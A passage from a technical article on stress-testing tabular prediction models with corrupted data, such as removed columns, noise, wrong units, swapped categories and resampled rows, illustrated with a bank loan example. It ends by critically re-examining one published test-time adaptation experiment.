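| Marginal draw | 1 + 2 × 9 × 1 | 19.0 |
| Mean (zero) | 1 + 9 × 1 | 10.0 |
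| Conditional draw | 1 + 2 × 9 × 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Retraining without $X_1$ | 1 + 9 × 0.1 | 1.9 |

Removing the same column from the same data increases the error by 18 under one rule and by 0.9 under another, a factor of 20. (A plain linear model cannot accept a missing marker.) The example is extreme because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are strongly related. If the columns were unrelated, a conditional draw would be the same as a marginal draw, and the rules would still differ by a factor of two.

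### Reliance on a column and loss of information

A simpler example separates two things that a drop in accuracy might mean. Column A is a series of fair coin flips, column B is an exact copy of A, and the label equals A. A model trained on this table happens to use only A, and it is always right. The tester now removes A:

| Replacement rule | Accuracy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal draw | 50% | The new value matches the old one half the time |
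| Most frequent value | 50% | Every row gets the same prediction |
| Missing marker, after training on complete rows | 50% | Every row takes the same default branch |
| Conditional draw | 100% | B reveals the value of A |
| Retraining without A | 100% | The new model uses B |

With A removed, B still contains all the information about the label, so the 50% score measures the model's reliance on A. A second model that used only B would score 100% with A removed by any of these rules, even though both models are perfect on intact data.

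Averaging over random column drops doesn't remove the distinction. If each column has a 20% chance of being replaced by a marginal draw, both models average 90% accuracy, because each is wrong half the time when its own column is replaced. A model retrained for each set of surviving columns would average 98%, since it has to guess only when both columns are gone, which happens in 4% of cases. The test would measure a loss of 10 percentage points, although the missing information accounts for only 2.

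When the credit bureau's feed fails, the bank needs to know how much its current model relies on the bureau's data, because the model cannot shift to other columns without retraining. But if the bank is deciding whether to cancel its subscription to that data, it has time to retrain, and testing the old model would overstate the data's value.

Published results show this gap on real tables. Cheng and colleagues also found that models trained without the removed columns consistently outperformed models trained on the full tables.

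They also tried filling single missing columns with CAAFE and OcTree, two tools that use a language model to write rules for deriving columns. When the column most correlated with the outcome was missing, OcTree's rules raised TabPFN's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.2%, about its level on intact data, but raised CatBoost's only from 66.3% to 66.6%. The rules may have recovered the column, or TabPFN may just have handled their output better than CatBoost did. One reason for caution is that CatBoost still scored about 83% with either tool when all 11 columns were removed, which no rule could achieve using only the columns left in the row.

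### Permutation importance and impossible rows

Statisticians have long used marginal draws for a different purpose, to measure how important a column is to a model. Leo Breiman introduced the method for random forests, which average many decision trees, in 2001. It shuffles column *j* and adds up the increase in loss *L* over the *N* rows:

$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

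Here $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row *i* with its value in column *j* taken from the shuffled column. A column drop on one column, with a new draw for each row, differs from this shuffle only in taking its replacements from the training column. Column drop therefore amounts to permutation importance for random sets of columns, and objections to one apply to the other.

The main objection is that independent replacement creates impossible rows. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status means the model must make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Our 27-year-old with 310 months of credit history would have taken out a first loan at age one.

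The training data contains no such rows, so the model has to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch use a simulation with a known right answer to show what can go wrong. They generate ten columns and an outcome that is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. Columns 1 to 5 each have a weight of 1, and column 9 has a weight of 1.2. When all columns are independent, permutation importance ranks them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When columns 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, it ranks them above columns 3 to 5, and often above column 9, for random forests and neural networks. The ranking for linear models is still correct.

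The errors come from points that combine a high value of column 1 with a low value of column 2, or the reverse, where there are hardly any training rows. For such a point, a decision tree returns an average of training rows from one end of the data or the other, which can be far from the right value. Neural networks become erratic at these points, and two networks trained in the same way may give very different predictions. In a second simulation, the outcome depended only on column 1, but shuffling column 2 still changed a forest's predictions.

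Conditional draws and retraining avoid most of this extrapolation. In the same simulation, these methods gave columns 1 and 2 less importance when they were correlated, because each could partly replace the other. Hooker and Mentch also compared methods on real data, predicting hourly bicycle rentals from 14 columns. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling.

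Conditional draws are difficult in practice. Hooker and Mentch could calculate the exact conditional distribution because they had designed the data, and they note that this is very rarely possible. As a compromise, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes limiting how far a permutation can move values from the original data, and reports that its restricted measures identify the important columns much better.

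Impossible rows are less of a problem for a corruption test than for a measure of importance, because a faulty data pipeline can produce them too. If someone sorts one column of a spreadsheet without the rest, or joins two tables on the wrong customer number, each applicant gets somebody else's credit history. Drawing a new value for each row from the column's marginal distribution simulates this fault. The model's erratic behaviour on a 27-year-old with 310 months of credit is then part of the harm the tester wants to measure.

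A marginal draw, which replaces the removed value with one from a random row, is realistic only for faults that mix up values. When a column arrives empty, the deployed model never receives another applicant's credit history, so a marginal draw can overstate the harm. It also overstates the harm if the bank's software already rejects credit histories that are too long for the applicant's age. Filling with the mean can also produce impossible rows. An average credit history of 120 months would be plausible for a 40-year-old, but it would mean that a 27-year-old first borrowed at 17.

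### How the rule can decide the result

Cheng and colleagues fill removed numerical columns with the training mean and categorical columns with the most frequent category. They argue that this simulates lost columns better than the alternatives, and they say that another tabular toolkit does the same. They reject zero and other arbitrary values because these would artificially shift the data's distribution.

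Filling with the mean also shifts the distribution, because a column that used to vary becomes constant. Drawing from the column's marginal distribution preserves that distribution but breaks the column's relationship with the other columns. Only a draw from the correct conditional distribution, given the other columns, preserves both. Avoiding artificial shifts is therefore not a reason to prefer the mean, though the mean may still be a good choice if the deployed software fills missing values with it.

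Their own comparison shows how much this choice affects accuracy. They tested six models with three rules for removed values: the mean, random values, and each model's default handling. The results below are accuracies with about half the columns removed. TabTransformer is a neural network for tables, and Llama 3-8B is a general language model that receives each row as text.

| Model | Own default | Mean or most frequent value | Random value |
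|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 74.1% | 80.3% | 69.8% |
| CatBoost | 73.3% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3-8B | 72.0% | 67.7% | 50.2% |
| XGBoost | 67.3% | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.9% | 80.3% | 58.5% |
| TabTransformer | 46.9% | 51.3% | 45.9% |

The multilayer perceptron ranks fifth under the default rules, ties for first when the mean replaces removed values, and ranks fourth when random values do. CatBoost ranks first only with random values. Llama 3-8B does best under its own default, which needs no replacement value because a text prompt can leave a column out.

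These figures probably come from a single dataset. The results for CatBoost and TabPFN with the mean exactly match those Cheng and colleagues give elsewhere for a table with 11 columns, and their only classification table of that width covers 918 heart patients. The exact ranking may not hold on other tables, but a difference of 16 percentage points for the same network and the same removed columns is too large to ignore.

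By default, the perceptron replaces missing values with zero. If a tester first rescales every numerical column to have a mean of zero, as is common for neural networks, then filling with zero and filling with the mean should give the same result. The large gap between them suggests that zero was not the mean here, but perhaps a literal zero on the original scale. In a credit history, that would mean the applicant has never borrowed. A test description that says "filled with zero" is therefore incomplete unless it also states whether the tester filled in the zeros before or after rescaling.

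XGBoost did slightly worse with its built-in handling of missing values than with random values. A likely reason is that the training data had no missing values, so training couldn't determine which branch they should follow at each split.

In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) tested whether TABULA-8B, their language model for tables, could still predict well after columns were removed. On 32 datasets, they ranked the columns by importance to an XGBoost model and removed one to five of them, starting from either the most or the least important. TABULA-8B made its predictions with 0, 4, 16 or 32 labelled example rows in its prompt.

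For comparison, Gardner and colleagues trained XGBoost on tables with randomly chosen values set to missing, which gave it the chance to learn useful default branches. They then marked the removed columns as missing in otherwise complete test rows. Such training, they note, slightly lowers accuracy but lets the model handle missing columns later. They give the share of training values set to missing as 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of columns removed in the test. This would make every training value missing when *k* = 1, so the share they actually used is unclear.

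As more columns were removed, TABULA-8B's accuracy fell at a rate similar to or slower than XGBoost's. XGBoost remained more accurate overall because it had learned from each dataset's full training data. The results appear only as curves, without accuracy figures, so readers can compare the slopes but not calculate the exact loss per column. With more than eight example rows, removing unimportant columns improved TABULA-8B's accuracy.

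The two designs use XGBoost differently. Cheng and colleagues report that tree-based models are especially vulnerable to lost columns, but in their main tests they replace the missing values with the mean and give the trees no special preparation. Gardner and colleagues prepare XGBoost for missing values and then treat its decline as the standard for a robust model. The studies also differ in their datasets and procedures, so the effect of the preparation alone is unknown. Neither result describes how XGBoost in general responds to missing columns.

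Even among ways of filling gaps, the choice can matter more as damage increases. *Data Language Models* tests XGBoost with scattered missing cells after training on complete tables. With 10% of the test values missing, the area under the ROC curve is 0.902 with the mean and 0.909 when the filler comes from the most similar rows. With 70% missing, the figures are 0.642 and 0.689. (The paper's score for intact data, 0.924, covers 15 datasets but is identical to its average for a larger set of 18, so the total decline is uncertain. The comparison between the two fillers doesn't depend on it.)

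The bank should therefore first find out what its own software does when a field arrives empty, and use that rule in the test. If the software passes a missing marker to XGBoost, the bank should also check whether the column had any missing values in the training data. If it had none, filling with the mean may work better. The bank can compare the two methods on past applications and switch without retraining the model.

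## Perturbing numbers and categories and setting the severity

Many faults fill a cell with a wrong value instead of emptying it. For example, a supplier might start sending yearly incomes instead of monthly ones, or a clerk might pick the wrong menu entry. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) is a web tool that injects errors into tables and repairs them. It describes such faults with three settings. The error type is what happens to a cell, the error mechanism determines which rows it happens to, and the error rate is the share of cells affected. The mechanisms extend MCAR, MAR and MNAR from missing values to wrong ones.

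The table below shows some common error types. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) lists 35. The noise formulas come from Kim and colleagues. The scaling follows *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021), a library for testing models against data errors, and the swaps and typos follow tab_err, the error library that CURED uses. In the formulas, *x* is the original value and $\sigma_j$ is the column's standard deviation in the training data.

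| Operation | New value | Real fault | Columns where it makes no sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | $x + z\sigma_j$, with $z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 0.1^2)$ | Imprecise measurement | Categories, yes/no columns, identifiers |
| Uniform noise | $x + u\sigma_j$, with $u \sim \mathcal{U}(-0.1, 0.1)$ | Coarse rounding | The same |
| Scaling | $kx$, with *k* = 10, 100 or 1,000 | Wrong unit | Categories, and numbers without a unit, such as counts |
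| Category swap | Another category from the same column | Wrong menu entry | Continuous numbers, and names or identifiers that are unique to each row |
| Unseen category | A value absent from the training data | New or renamed code | Numbers, and yes/no columns |
| Typo | *x* with one letter replaced by a neighbouring key | Mistyping | Anything people choose from a menu |

Software can check only part of the last column. tab_err has a function that lists the valid columns for each error type, but a postcode stored as a number looks like any other number, and multiplying a postcode by ten doesn't imitate a real fault.

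### Noise

If income has a standard deviation of 1,200, Gaussian noise at a setting of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 120, so it keeps an income of 2,900 between 2,780 and 3,020 about two-thirds of the time. Uniform noise at the same setting always keeps it within that range, and its standard deviation is only 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.058 of the column's. Two tests that both use a setting of 0.1 can therefore differ in strength by a factor of 1.7.

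Noise at 0.1 is weak in either form. For a normally distributed column, the next table shows how closely the noisy values follow the original ones and what share of rows cross a tree's split at the median. If the noise is *s* times the column's standard deviation, that share is arctan(*s*)/π.

| Noise, in standard deviations of the column | Correlation with the original values | Rows that change sides |
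|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 44% |

Schelter and colleagues draw the standard deviation of their noise from the range 2 to 5 but do not give its unit. If the unit is the column's own standard deviation, their mildest noise is 20 times as strong as that of Kim and colleagues and destroys most of the column's information. If it is the unit the column is recorded in, noise of this size is negligible for incomes but overwhelming for a count of an applicant's loans.

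Models can respond very differently to the same noise in a column of small whole numbers. If the number of existing loans has a standard deviation of 1.2, noise scaled to a tenth of that has a standard deviation of 0.12. Decision trees commonly place thresholds midway between neighbouring training values, here at 1.5 and 2.5. To move a 2 across either threshold, the noise must exceed 0.5 in size, or 4.2 standard deviations. This happens in about 3 cases out of 100,000 with Gaussian noise and never with uniform noise. A boosted tree model's predictions therefore stay almost exactly the same, while a neural network receives a slightly different input in every row, such as 2.07 or 1.88 instead of 2.

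The trees would look more robust in this test, but only because of where their thresholds are relative to the whole numbers. The advantage shrinks in a column such as age, where the standard deviation is 12 years. There the noise moves the value by more than half a year in 68% of rows, and a shift of that size is often large enough to cross a threshold.

The effect of the noise also depends on where it enters the software. If a later step rounds the number of loans to the nearest integer, it removes nearly all the noise. If that step cuts off the decimals instead, about half of the 2s become 1s.

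Kim and colleagues' formulas do not exclude the 0/1 columns that encode categories. Applied as written, they can produce an applicant who is 1.04 salaried and −0.03 retired, a record that no data feed would deliver. This change doesn't affect trees that split at 0.5, but it does affect networks, so noise on these columns tests only some of the models.

A single extreme value can also inflate the standard deviation. In a group of 100 applicants, one income of one million raises it from 1,200 to about 99,000. Noise set to 0.1 of that would have a standard deviation of 9,900, more than most applicants earn. tab_err's outlier operation uses the interquartile range instead, which a single extreme value barely affects. By default, it pushes each value away from the mean by about half that range, then adds a little noise. But if at least three-quarters of applicants have no past bankruptcies, the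 interquartile range of that column is zero, so the operation adds no noise and, by the stated rule, doesn't push the values either.

### Wrong units

Schelter and colleagues give the example of a program that records durations in milliseconds instead of seconds, which multiplies them by 1,000. But not all unit errors multiply values by a power of ten. Recording yearly instead of monthly income multiplies it by 12, and recording a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius multiplies it by 1.8 and adds 32. tab_err therefore accepts any conversion function.

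A tester must apply the conversion to the raw values, before standardisation. Suppose the mean income is 2,600 and the standard deviation is 1,200. An income of 1,850 then has a standardised value of −0.63. Multiplying that by 10 gives −6.3, which corresponds to an income of −4,900. Multiplying the raw income by 10, as the real fault does, gives 18,500, whose standardised value is +13.3. Converting after standardisation therefore shifts this income in the wrong direction.

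Unit errors reverse the pattern seen with noise on whole numbers. Suppose a tree model splits income at 1,500, 2,500 and 4,000:

| Recorded income | Where the tree model puts it | Standardised input to a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,850 (correct) | Between 1,500 and 2,500 | −0.6 |
| 18,500 | Above 4,000 | 13.3 |
| 185,000 | Above 4,000 | 152 |
| 1,850,000 | Above 4,000 | 1,540 |

The tree model gives the same prediction for all three wrong values, because it has no threshold above 4,000. A neural network can react more and more strongly, since its input keeps growing. The severity levels 10, 100 and 1,000 are then three different tests for the network and a single test repeated for the trees. (A network whose software caps extreme inputs behaves more like the trees here.)

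A bounded error can still be serious, because the tree model now treats a low earner as one of the richest applicants. An applicant who really earns 4,100 is unaffected, whatever the factor. If the fault multiplies the whole column by 10, everybody who earns more than 400 falls into the top group, and the model can no longer distinguish their incomes.

### Swapped, unseen and misspelt categories

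A category swap needs a rule for choosing the wrong category. tab_err offers uniform and frequency-based weights. If a column has *K* categories with frequencies *p*, and the swap must change the original category *c*, the probabilities of getting *c′* are

$$P_{\text{uniform}}(c' \mid c) = \frac{1}{K-1}, \qquad P_{\text{frequency}}(c' \mid c) = \frac{p_{c'}}{1-p_c}$$

This choice matters most for rare categories. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants are salaried, 150 are self-employed and 50 are retired, and the tester changes the category of 10% of each group. With uniform weights, about 48 salaried or self-employed applicants are relabeled as retired, so 51% of the applicants recorded as retired are not. With frequency-based weights, about 21 are relabeled as retired, and the share falls to 32%.

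Another variant exchanges values between rows within a column, which leaves the frequency of each category unchanged. *Out in the Wild* (Papastergios and Gounaris, 2025) uses it to test the foundation model TabPFN v2 on 67 datasets. Schelter and colleagues also swap values between columns, as when someone types their age into the field for years of employment.

All these swaps affect scattered rows, but some real faults are systematic. If a supplier renumbers its employment codes, every salaried applicant may be recorded as self-employed. A tester can imitate this by applying the same category swap to the whole column.

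A misspelling usually turns a category into one the model did not see in training. tab_err's typo operation replaces a letter with one from a bordering key, so "salaried" might become "salatied". Under the usual 0/1 encoding, "salatied" matches no known category, and the software either stops with an error or sets all the employment columns to zero. The model then loses as much information from one wrong letter as from a new word. Schelter and colleagues' encoding errors, which turn "a" into "á", have the same effect. A language model that reads the row as text may still recognise the word.

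An unseen category may be correct. If the bank adds "platform worker" to its form, the rows that use it are correct and the model is out of date. If the software converts unknown categories into missing markers, testing with unseen categories only repeats a missing-value test.

Dates need their own operations. *PuckTrick* (2025), another error library, shifts dates in time or changes their format. Swapping day and month turns 3 April into 4 March, but it turns 25 April into an impossible date, which the software can catch.

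### Resampling rows instead of changing cells

Two of Kim and colleagues' six corruptions, called "Numerical" and "Categorical", alter no cell. They change how often each test row appears. For the numerical version, an XGBoost model first identifies the most important numerical column, *j\**. The tester then fits a normal distribution to that column's training values, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and draws test rows in inverse proportion to their likelihood under it:

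$$P(\text{row } i) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(x_{ij^*} \mid \mu, \sigma)^{-1}}{\sum_{i'} \mathcal{N}(x_{i'j^*} \mid \mu, \sigma)^{-1}}$$

Each row's weight is thus proportional to $e^{z^2/2}$, where *z* is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. Here is an example with five applicants, a mean income of 2,600 and a standard deviation of 1,200:

| Income | *z* | Weight | Chance per draw | Repaid |
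|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | −1 | 1.65 | 12.9% | no |
| 2,000 | −0.5 | 1.13 | 8.8% | no |
| 2,600 | 0 | 1.00 | 7.8% | yes |
| 3,800 | 1 | 1.65 | 12.9% | yes |
| 5,000 | 2 | 7.39 | 57.6% | yes |

In the original test set, 60% of applicants repaid, while the expected share in the resampled set is 78%, although no label has changed. This is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The repayment rate rises because income and repayment are correlated.

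The weights grow so fast that a single row can make up most of the sample. An applicant who earns 8,600 is 5 standard deviations above the mean and has a weight of about 268,000. Among 1,000 other applicants with normally distributed incomes, that person would make up roughly 99% of the rows drawn with replacement. The test would then measure little more than the prediction for one applicant. A tester can reduce this effect by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. The power would also serve as a severity setting, which Kim and colleagues' formula lacks.

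The categorical version weights each row by 1/$p_k$, where $p_k$ is the training frequency of the row's category in the most important categorical column. If the test set has the same frequencies as the training set, all categories become equally common. For example, if 80% of applicants are salaried, 15% self-employed and 5% retired, each group would make up a third after weighting. If the groups' default rates are 5%, 20% and 10% respectively, the overall default rate rises from 7.5% to 11.7%.

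Unlike the other operations, resampling cannot create impossible applicants, because every row is a real record with its own label. But it can only change the mix of applicants already in the bank's test data, and it acts on one column at a time.

Kim and colleagues also used the numerical version, on a separate dataset, to tune the settings of their method and several competitors, so this kind of shift was not entirely new for those methods.

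### When the correct answer changes too

Adding fog to a photograph of a dog doesn't change the correct answer, but recording a yearly income of 30,000 as 300,000 may, depending on what the label is. In the loan table, the label is the actual repayment, which stays the same. The best prediction for the altered row may still be different, because people who earn 300,000 probably repay more often, so a model that raises its estimate is responding correctly to the row. The test still measures the harm the fault would cause, but this harm is not evidence of a defect in the model. If the label is instead a decision that follows from the row, such as whether the applicant meets an income requirement, the correct label itself can change, and a tester who kept the old label would then mark correct answers as wrong.

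The best prediction also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose 85% of applicants who earn 30,000 repay, and 98% of those who earn 300,000 do. One applicant in 1,000 really earns 300,000. One in ten earns 30,000, and 1% of their incomes are recorded with an extra zero, which is also one applicant in 1,000. Half of the recorded incomes of 300,000 are then false, and if the other columns give no clue, the best estimate of the probability of repayment for such a row is 91.5%. Without the fault it would be 98%, and in a test that contains only corrupted rows it would be 85%.

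It would be a mistake to reward a model simply because its predictions don't change. A model that ignores income is unaffected by every error in that column, but it probably makes poor loan decisions. Rewarding unchanged predictions is less of a problem when the noise is small, because changing an income from 2,900 to 2,950 rarely changes the right answer, except close to a fixed limit.

Different corruptions can also push predictions in opposite directions. In Islam and colleagues' tests on Adult, a census table used to predict whether a person has a high income, missing values often pushed predictions towards the more common class, while scaling could push them the other way. One fault might make a bank wrongly refuse loans and another might make it wrongly approve them, even if both reduced accuracy by the same amount.

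### Setting the severity

Image researchers can calibrate severity by measuring how much a picture has changed. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, a study of image classifiers that base each prediction on human-readable concepts, used two such measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error (MSE) between the clean and the corrupted image, in decibels:

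$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings for six corruptions of their own design before they tested any model. They measured 500 images per dataset and aimed for a PSNR near 25 at level 1 and 12 to 14 at level 5.

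Corruptions at the same level still differed in difficulty. At level 5 on ImageNet, covering a patch of the image gave a PSNR of 11.8, against 13.4 for Gaussian noise, so the patch did more damage by this measure. But the three models classified 47 to 54% of the patched images correctly and only 5 to 9% of the noisy ones. SSIM correctly ranks the noise as more damaging (0.17, against 0.67 for the patch), but it misranks JPEG compression, which scored better than patches on both measures yet reduced all three models' accuracy more. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat levels as comparable only within one type of corruption.

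Tables have no agreed counterpart to PSNR or SSIM. A tester could calculate the average squared change in a column, in units of its variance. For the incomes above, this gives:

| Corruption of the income column | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise at 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Gaussian noise at 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Marginal draw in 20% of rows | 0.4 |
| Multiplication by 10 in 10% of rows | 46 |
| Multiplication by 1,000 in 10% of rows | 570,000 |

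The last two corruptions differ by a factor of about 12,000, but a tree model may give the same output for both. The measure also has no natural meaning for categories and doesn't reflect how much the column matters to the prediction. Testers therefore use simpler scales.

The most common measure of severity is the share of data that the tester changes. It is easy to understand and works for every type of column, but researchers measure it differently. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) corrupts 10, 20 or 30% of cells. Papastergios and Gounaris corrupt 10, 20 or 40% of rows, but in only about a fifth of the columns, so their 20% amounts to roughly 4% of the cells. The share also doesn't specify how much each value changes.

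Standard deviations measure how far values move only in numerical columns, and outliers and whole numbers cause the problems described above. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), the report on a tabular foundation model, uses a related scale, the signal-to-noise ratio. It compares matched versions of synthetic tables that differ only in noise, so that differences in performance come from the noise. This method requires knowing how much of each value is signal, which nobody knows for a real table.

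Some suites use the same level numbers for corruptions measured on different scales. For the Adult dataset, Islam and colleagues define levels 1, 3 and 5 as noise with a standard deviation of 2, 3.5 and 5, multiplication by 10, 100 and 1,000, or growing shares of rows with missing values, depending on the corruption. There is no reason to expect level 3 to be equally hard in all three cases.

Alternatively, the tester can strengthen each corruption until a fixed reference model loses, say, 5 percentage points of accuracy. Each level then represents the same loss across corruptions and tables, at least for that model. For any other model, the result depends on the choice of reference. In the example with the number of loans, noise at 0.1 doesn't harm a tree model. Noise must reach 0.25 to move even 10% of the values by more than half a loan, so with a tree as the reference, a neural network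 would also be tested with the stronger noise. Some target losses are also impossible to reach, because increasing a multiplication factor eventually has no further effect on trees.

Averaging over several reference models reduces this dependence. Islam and colleagues' five models for Adult, which include boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN, could serve as the panel. Their average error ranged from 14.7% to 26.3% across all 15 settings. On small photographs, the average error of four image models ranged from 8.3% to 75.0% at the same numbered levels. The range on Adult is narrower partly because Adult has only two classes, and always guessing the more common one is right about three-quarters of the time. A target in percentage points therefore has to be chosen to suit the table.

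The remaining option is to take the severity from the organisation's own records of past faults. This is the only scale that refers to real conditions, but it doesn't apply to other organisations, and the records contain only the faults somebody noticed. Automatic detection helps only partly. The cleaning method in CURED found about 65% of the errors that Chandler and colleagues had injected and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the correct cells. If 1% of a bank's cells were wrong, about half of the cells it flagged would contain no error.

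A panel of reference models seems the best of these scales for comparing models across many tables, provided that the tester also publishes the raw settings. The fault records are more useful for testing the bank's own model, as long as the bank doesn't reduce them to a yearly average. If yearly incomes arrive in place of monthly ones on three days a year, every row is wrong on those days, but the average over the year is only 0.8%. The bank should therefore multiply the whole income column by 12 and see how a day's decisions change.

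## Scoring a test, with one published experiment examined

To interpret a score on corrupted rows, readers also need the same trained models' score on intact rows, the score of a constant prediction, enough draws of the corruption to show how much the result varies, and separate results for each dataset. Kim and colleagues published most of the figures needed for their AdapTable experiment, which makes it a useful case to check.

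AdapTable is a test-time adaptation method, which means it uses unlabelled test rows to adjust a trained model's predictions. Kim and colleagues compared it with the unadapted model and with older methods that had worked well on images. They applied six corruptions to three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark whose test rows come from a different group or region than its training rows. The model was a multilayer perceptron, and they ran every test three times.

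Their main measure is macro F1. For a class *k*, let $TP_k$ be the number of its rows that the model classifies correctly, $FN_k$ the number it misses, and $FP_k$ the number of rows from other classes that it wrongly assigns to *k*. Then

$$F1_k = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F1_k$$

A rare class therefore counts as much as a common one. For intact rows they also report balanced accuracy, the average over classes of the share that the model gets right. The unadapted model had these macro F1 scores, with standard errors:

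| Test rows | HELOC | Voting | Childhood Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 38.2 ± 3.5 | 77.3 ± 0.4 | 47.9 ± 0.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.1 ± 0.0 | 76.6 ± 0.0 | 47.9 ± 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 33.0 ± 0.0 | 76.5 ± 0.0 | 47.9 ± 0.0 |
| Random drop | 31.4 ± 0.1 | 72.5 ± 0.2 | 47.9 ± 0.0 |
| Column drop | 32.3 ± 1.4 | 72.8 ± 0.4 | 47.9 ± 0.0 |
| "Numerical" (resampled rows) | 33.8 ± 0.2 | 76.3 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.0 |
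| "Categorical" (resampled rows) | 32.3 ± 0.3 | 85.2 ± 0.1 | 48.8 ± 0.0 |

### The score of a constant prediction

Suppose a model assigns every row to the same class, and that class makes up a share *p* of a two-class test set. Its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for that class and 0 for the other, so its macro F1 is

$$\frac{p}{1+p}$$

This cannot exceed 50. Balanced accuracy is always 50, because the model gets all of one class right and none of the other.

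On Childhood Lead, the unadapted model has a balanced accuracy of 50.0 and a macro F1 of 47.9 on intact rows. A model that gives every child the same answer would get these scores if about 92% of children belonged to the common class. No corruption can reduce such a model's score, and four of the six leave the macro F1 at exactly 47.9. The slight rises under the two resampling operations fit the same explanation, because a constant prediction scores 48.1 if the common class makes up 93% of the rows and 48.8 if it makes up 95%.

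Logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost also score 50.0 and 47.9 on this dataset, so the perceptron is not the cause. AdapTable's adjustment raises the perceptron's balanced accuracy to 69.2, which suggests that its original probabilities did distinguish between children but never crossed the 50% threshold. After adjustment, macro F1 falls from 60.9 on intact rows to 58.0 with random drop and 55.9 with column drop, so the corruptions do some damage. A tester could detect such damage without adaptation by using the area under the ROC curve, which needs no threshold, or by choosing a better threshold on validation data.

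HELOC has a similar problem. *Fully Test-time Adaptation for Tabular Data* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports 43.1% accuracy for a method that put every test row in one class, so that class makes up 43.1% of the test rows. Always predicting it gives a macro F1 of 30.1. Always predicting the other gives 36.3, which is higher than the unadapted model's score under any of the six corruptions (31.4 to 33.8). The training rows come from applicants with an external risk estimate above 63, and the test rows from those at 63 or below. Kim and colleagues note that the network's predictions lean towards the label frequencies of the training data, which differ from those of the test data.

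The unadapted model scored 38.2 on the intact HELOC data, so it could lose only about 8 points before reaching 30.1. Voting is therefore the only one of the three datasets on which its score could fall much.

### Intact rows and corrupted rows need the same models

The model scores 38.2 on intact HELOC rows and 33.1 on rows with Gaussian noise. The intact score has a standard error of 3.5 over three repetitions, or a standard deviation of about 6 points, while the scores with Gaussian noise hardly vary. The most likely reason is that Kim and colleagues trained a new network for each repetition on intact rows, but used a single network for the corrupted rows and changed only the random draws. If so, much of the 5.1-point drop may be a difference between networks rather than an effect of the noise.

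A comparison of the two noise operations supports this. At the settings used, the Gaussian noise has three times the variance of the uniform noise, yet the scores are 33.1 and 33.0. If noise were causing the loss, the stronger noise should cause more of it. The network given the corrupted rows may have scored about 33 on intact rows, in which case random drop lowered its score by less than 2 points instead of the apparent 6.8.

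Elsewhere in the paper, the unadapted model scores 47.6 on intact HELOC data. This probably explains why AdapTable's improvement on HELOC is given as up to 16% (from 47.6 to 63.7) in the abstract but up to 26% (from 38.2 to 64.5) in the results section.

Testers can avoid this problem by scoring each trained network on both versions of the rows and averaging the differences. Suppose three networks score 30, 38 and 46 on intact rows and 29, 37 and 45 on corrupted ones. Each average has a standard error of 4.6 points, so comparing the two averages would be inconclusive. But each network lost exactly 1 point, so the loss is clear.

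On Voting, Gaussian noise lowers the score by 0.7 points and random drop lowers it by 4.8. The standard deviation between repetitions on intact rows is also about 0.7 points, so the effect of noise could be a difference between networks, but the effect of random drop is too large for that. Both sizes are plausible, because the noise barely changes any value, while random drop probably changes at least six of the 54 columns in a typical row.

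The "intact" test rows in this experiment are already naturally shifted from the training rows, because Voting's test rows come from the southern United States and its training rows from other regions. By contrast, ImageNet-C and its relatives start from test images that resemble the training images. To isolate the effect of a corruption on a table, a tester would also need to apply it to held-out rows from the training population.

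### When corruption improves the score

The "Categorical" operation raises the Voting score from 77.3 to 85.2. Accuracy can rise because the operation doesn't damage the rows. It only resamples them so that rare categories of one important column appear more often. Suppose a model is right for 70% of the people in a category that covers 80% of the table, and for 95% of everyone else. Its accuracy is 75%. If resampling makes the two groups equally large, its accuracy rises to 82.5%, although neither the model nor any person's data has changed.

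The resampled Voting rows seem easier in general. LAME, an adaptation method that adjusts a model's outputs, scores 46.8 on the intact rows and 81.4 on the resampled ones.

Averaging over corruptions can hide real losses when one corruption raises the score, as "Categorical" does on Voting. The average loss there is 0.65 points over all six operations, but 2.4 points without "Categorical". It would be better to report resampling tests separately, along with the score in each category, because resampling changes the proportions of the categories but not how well the model does within them.

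### How many draws are enough

On HELOC, the standard error is 0.1 for random drop and 1.4 for column drop. The effects of random drop nearly average out over about 152,000 cells, but a column drop may or may not remove the network's most useful column.

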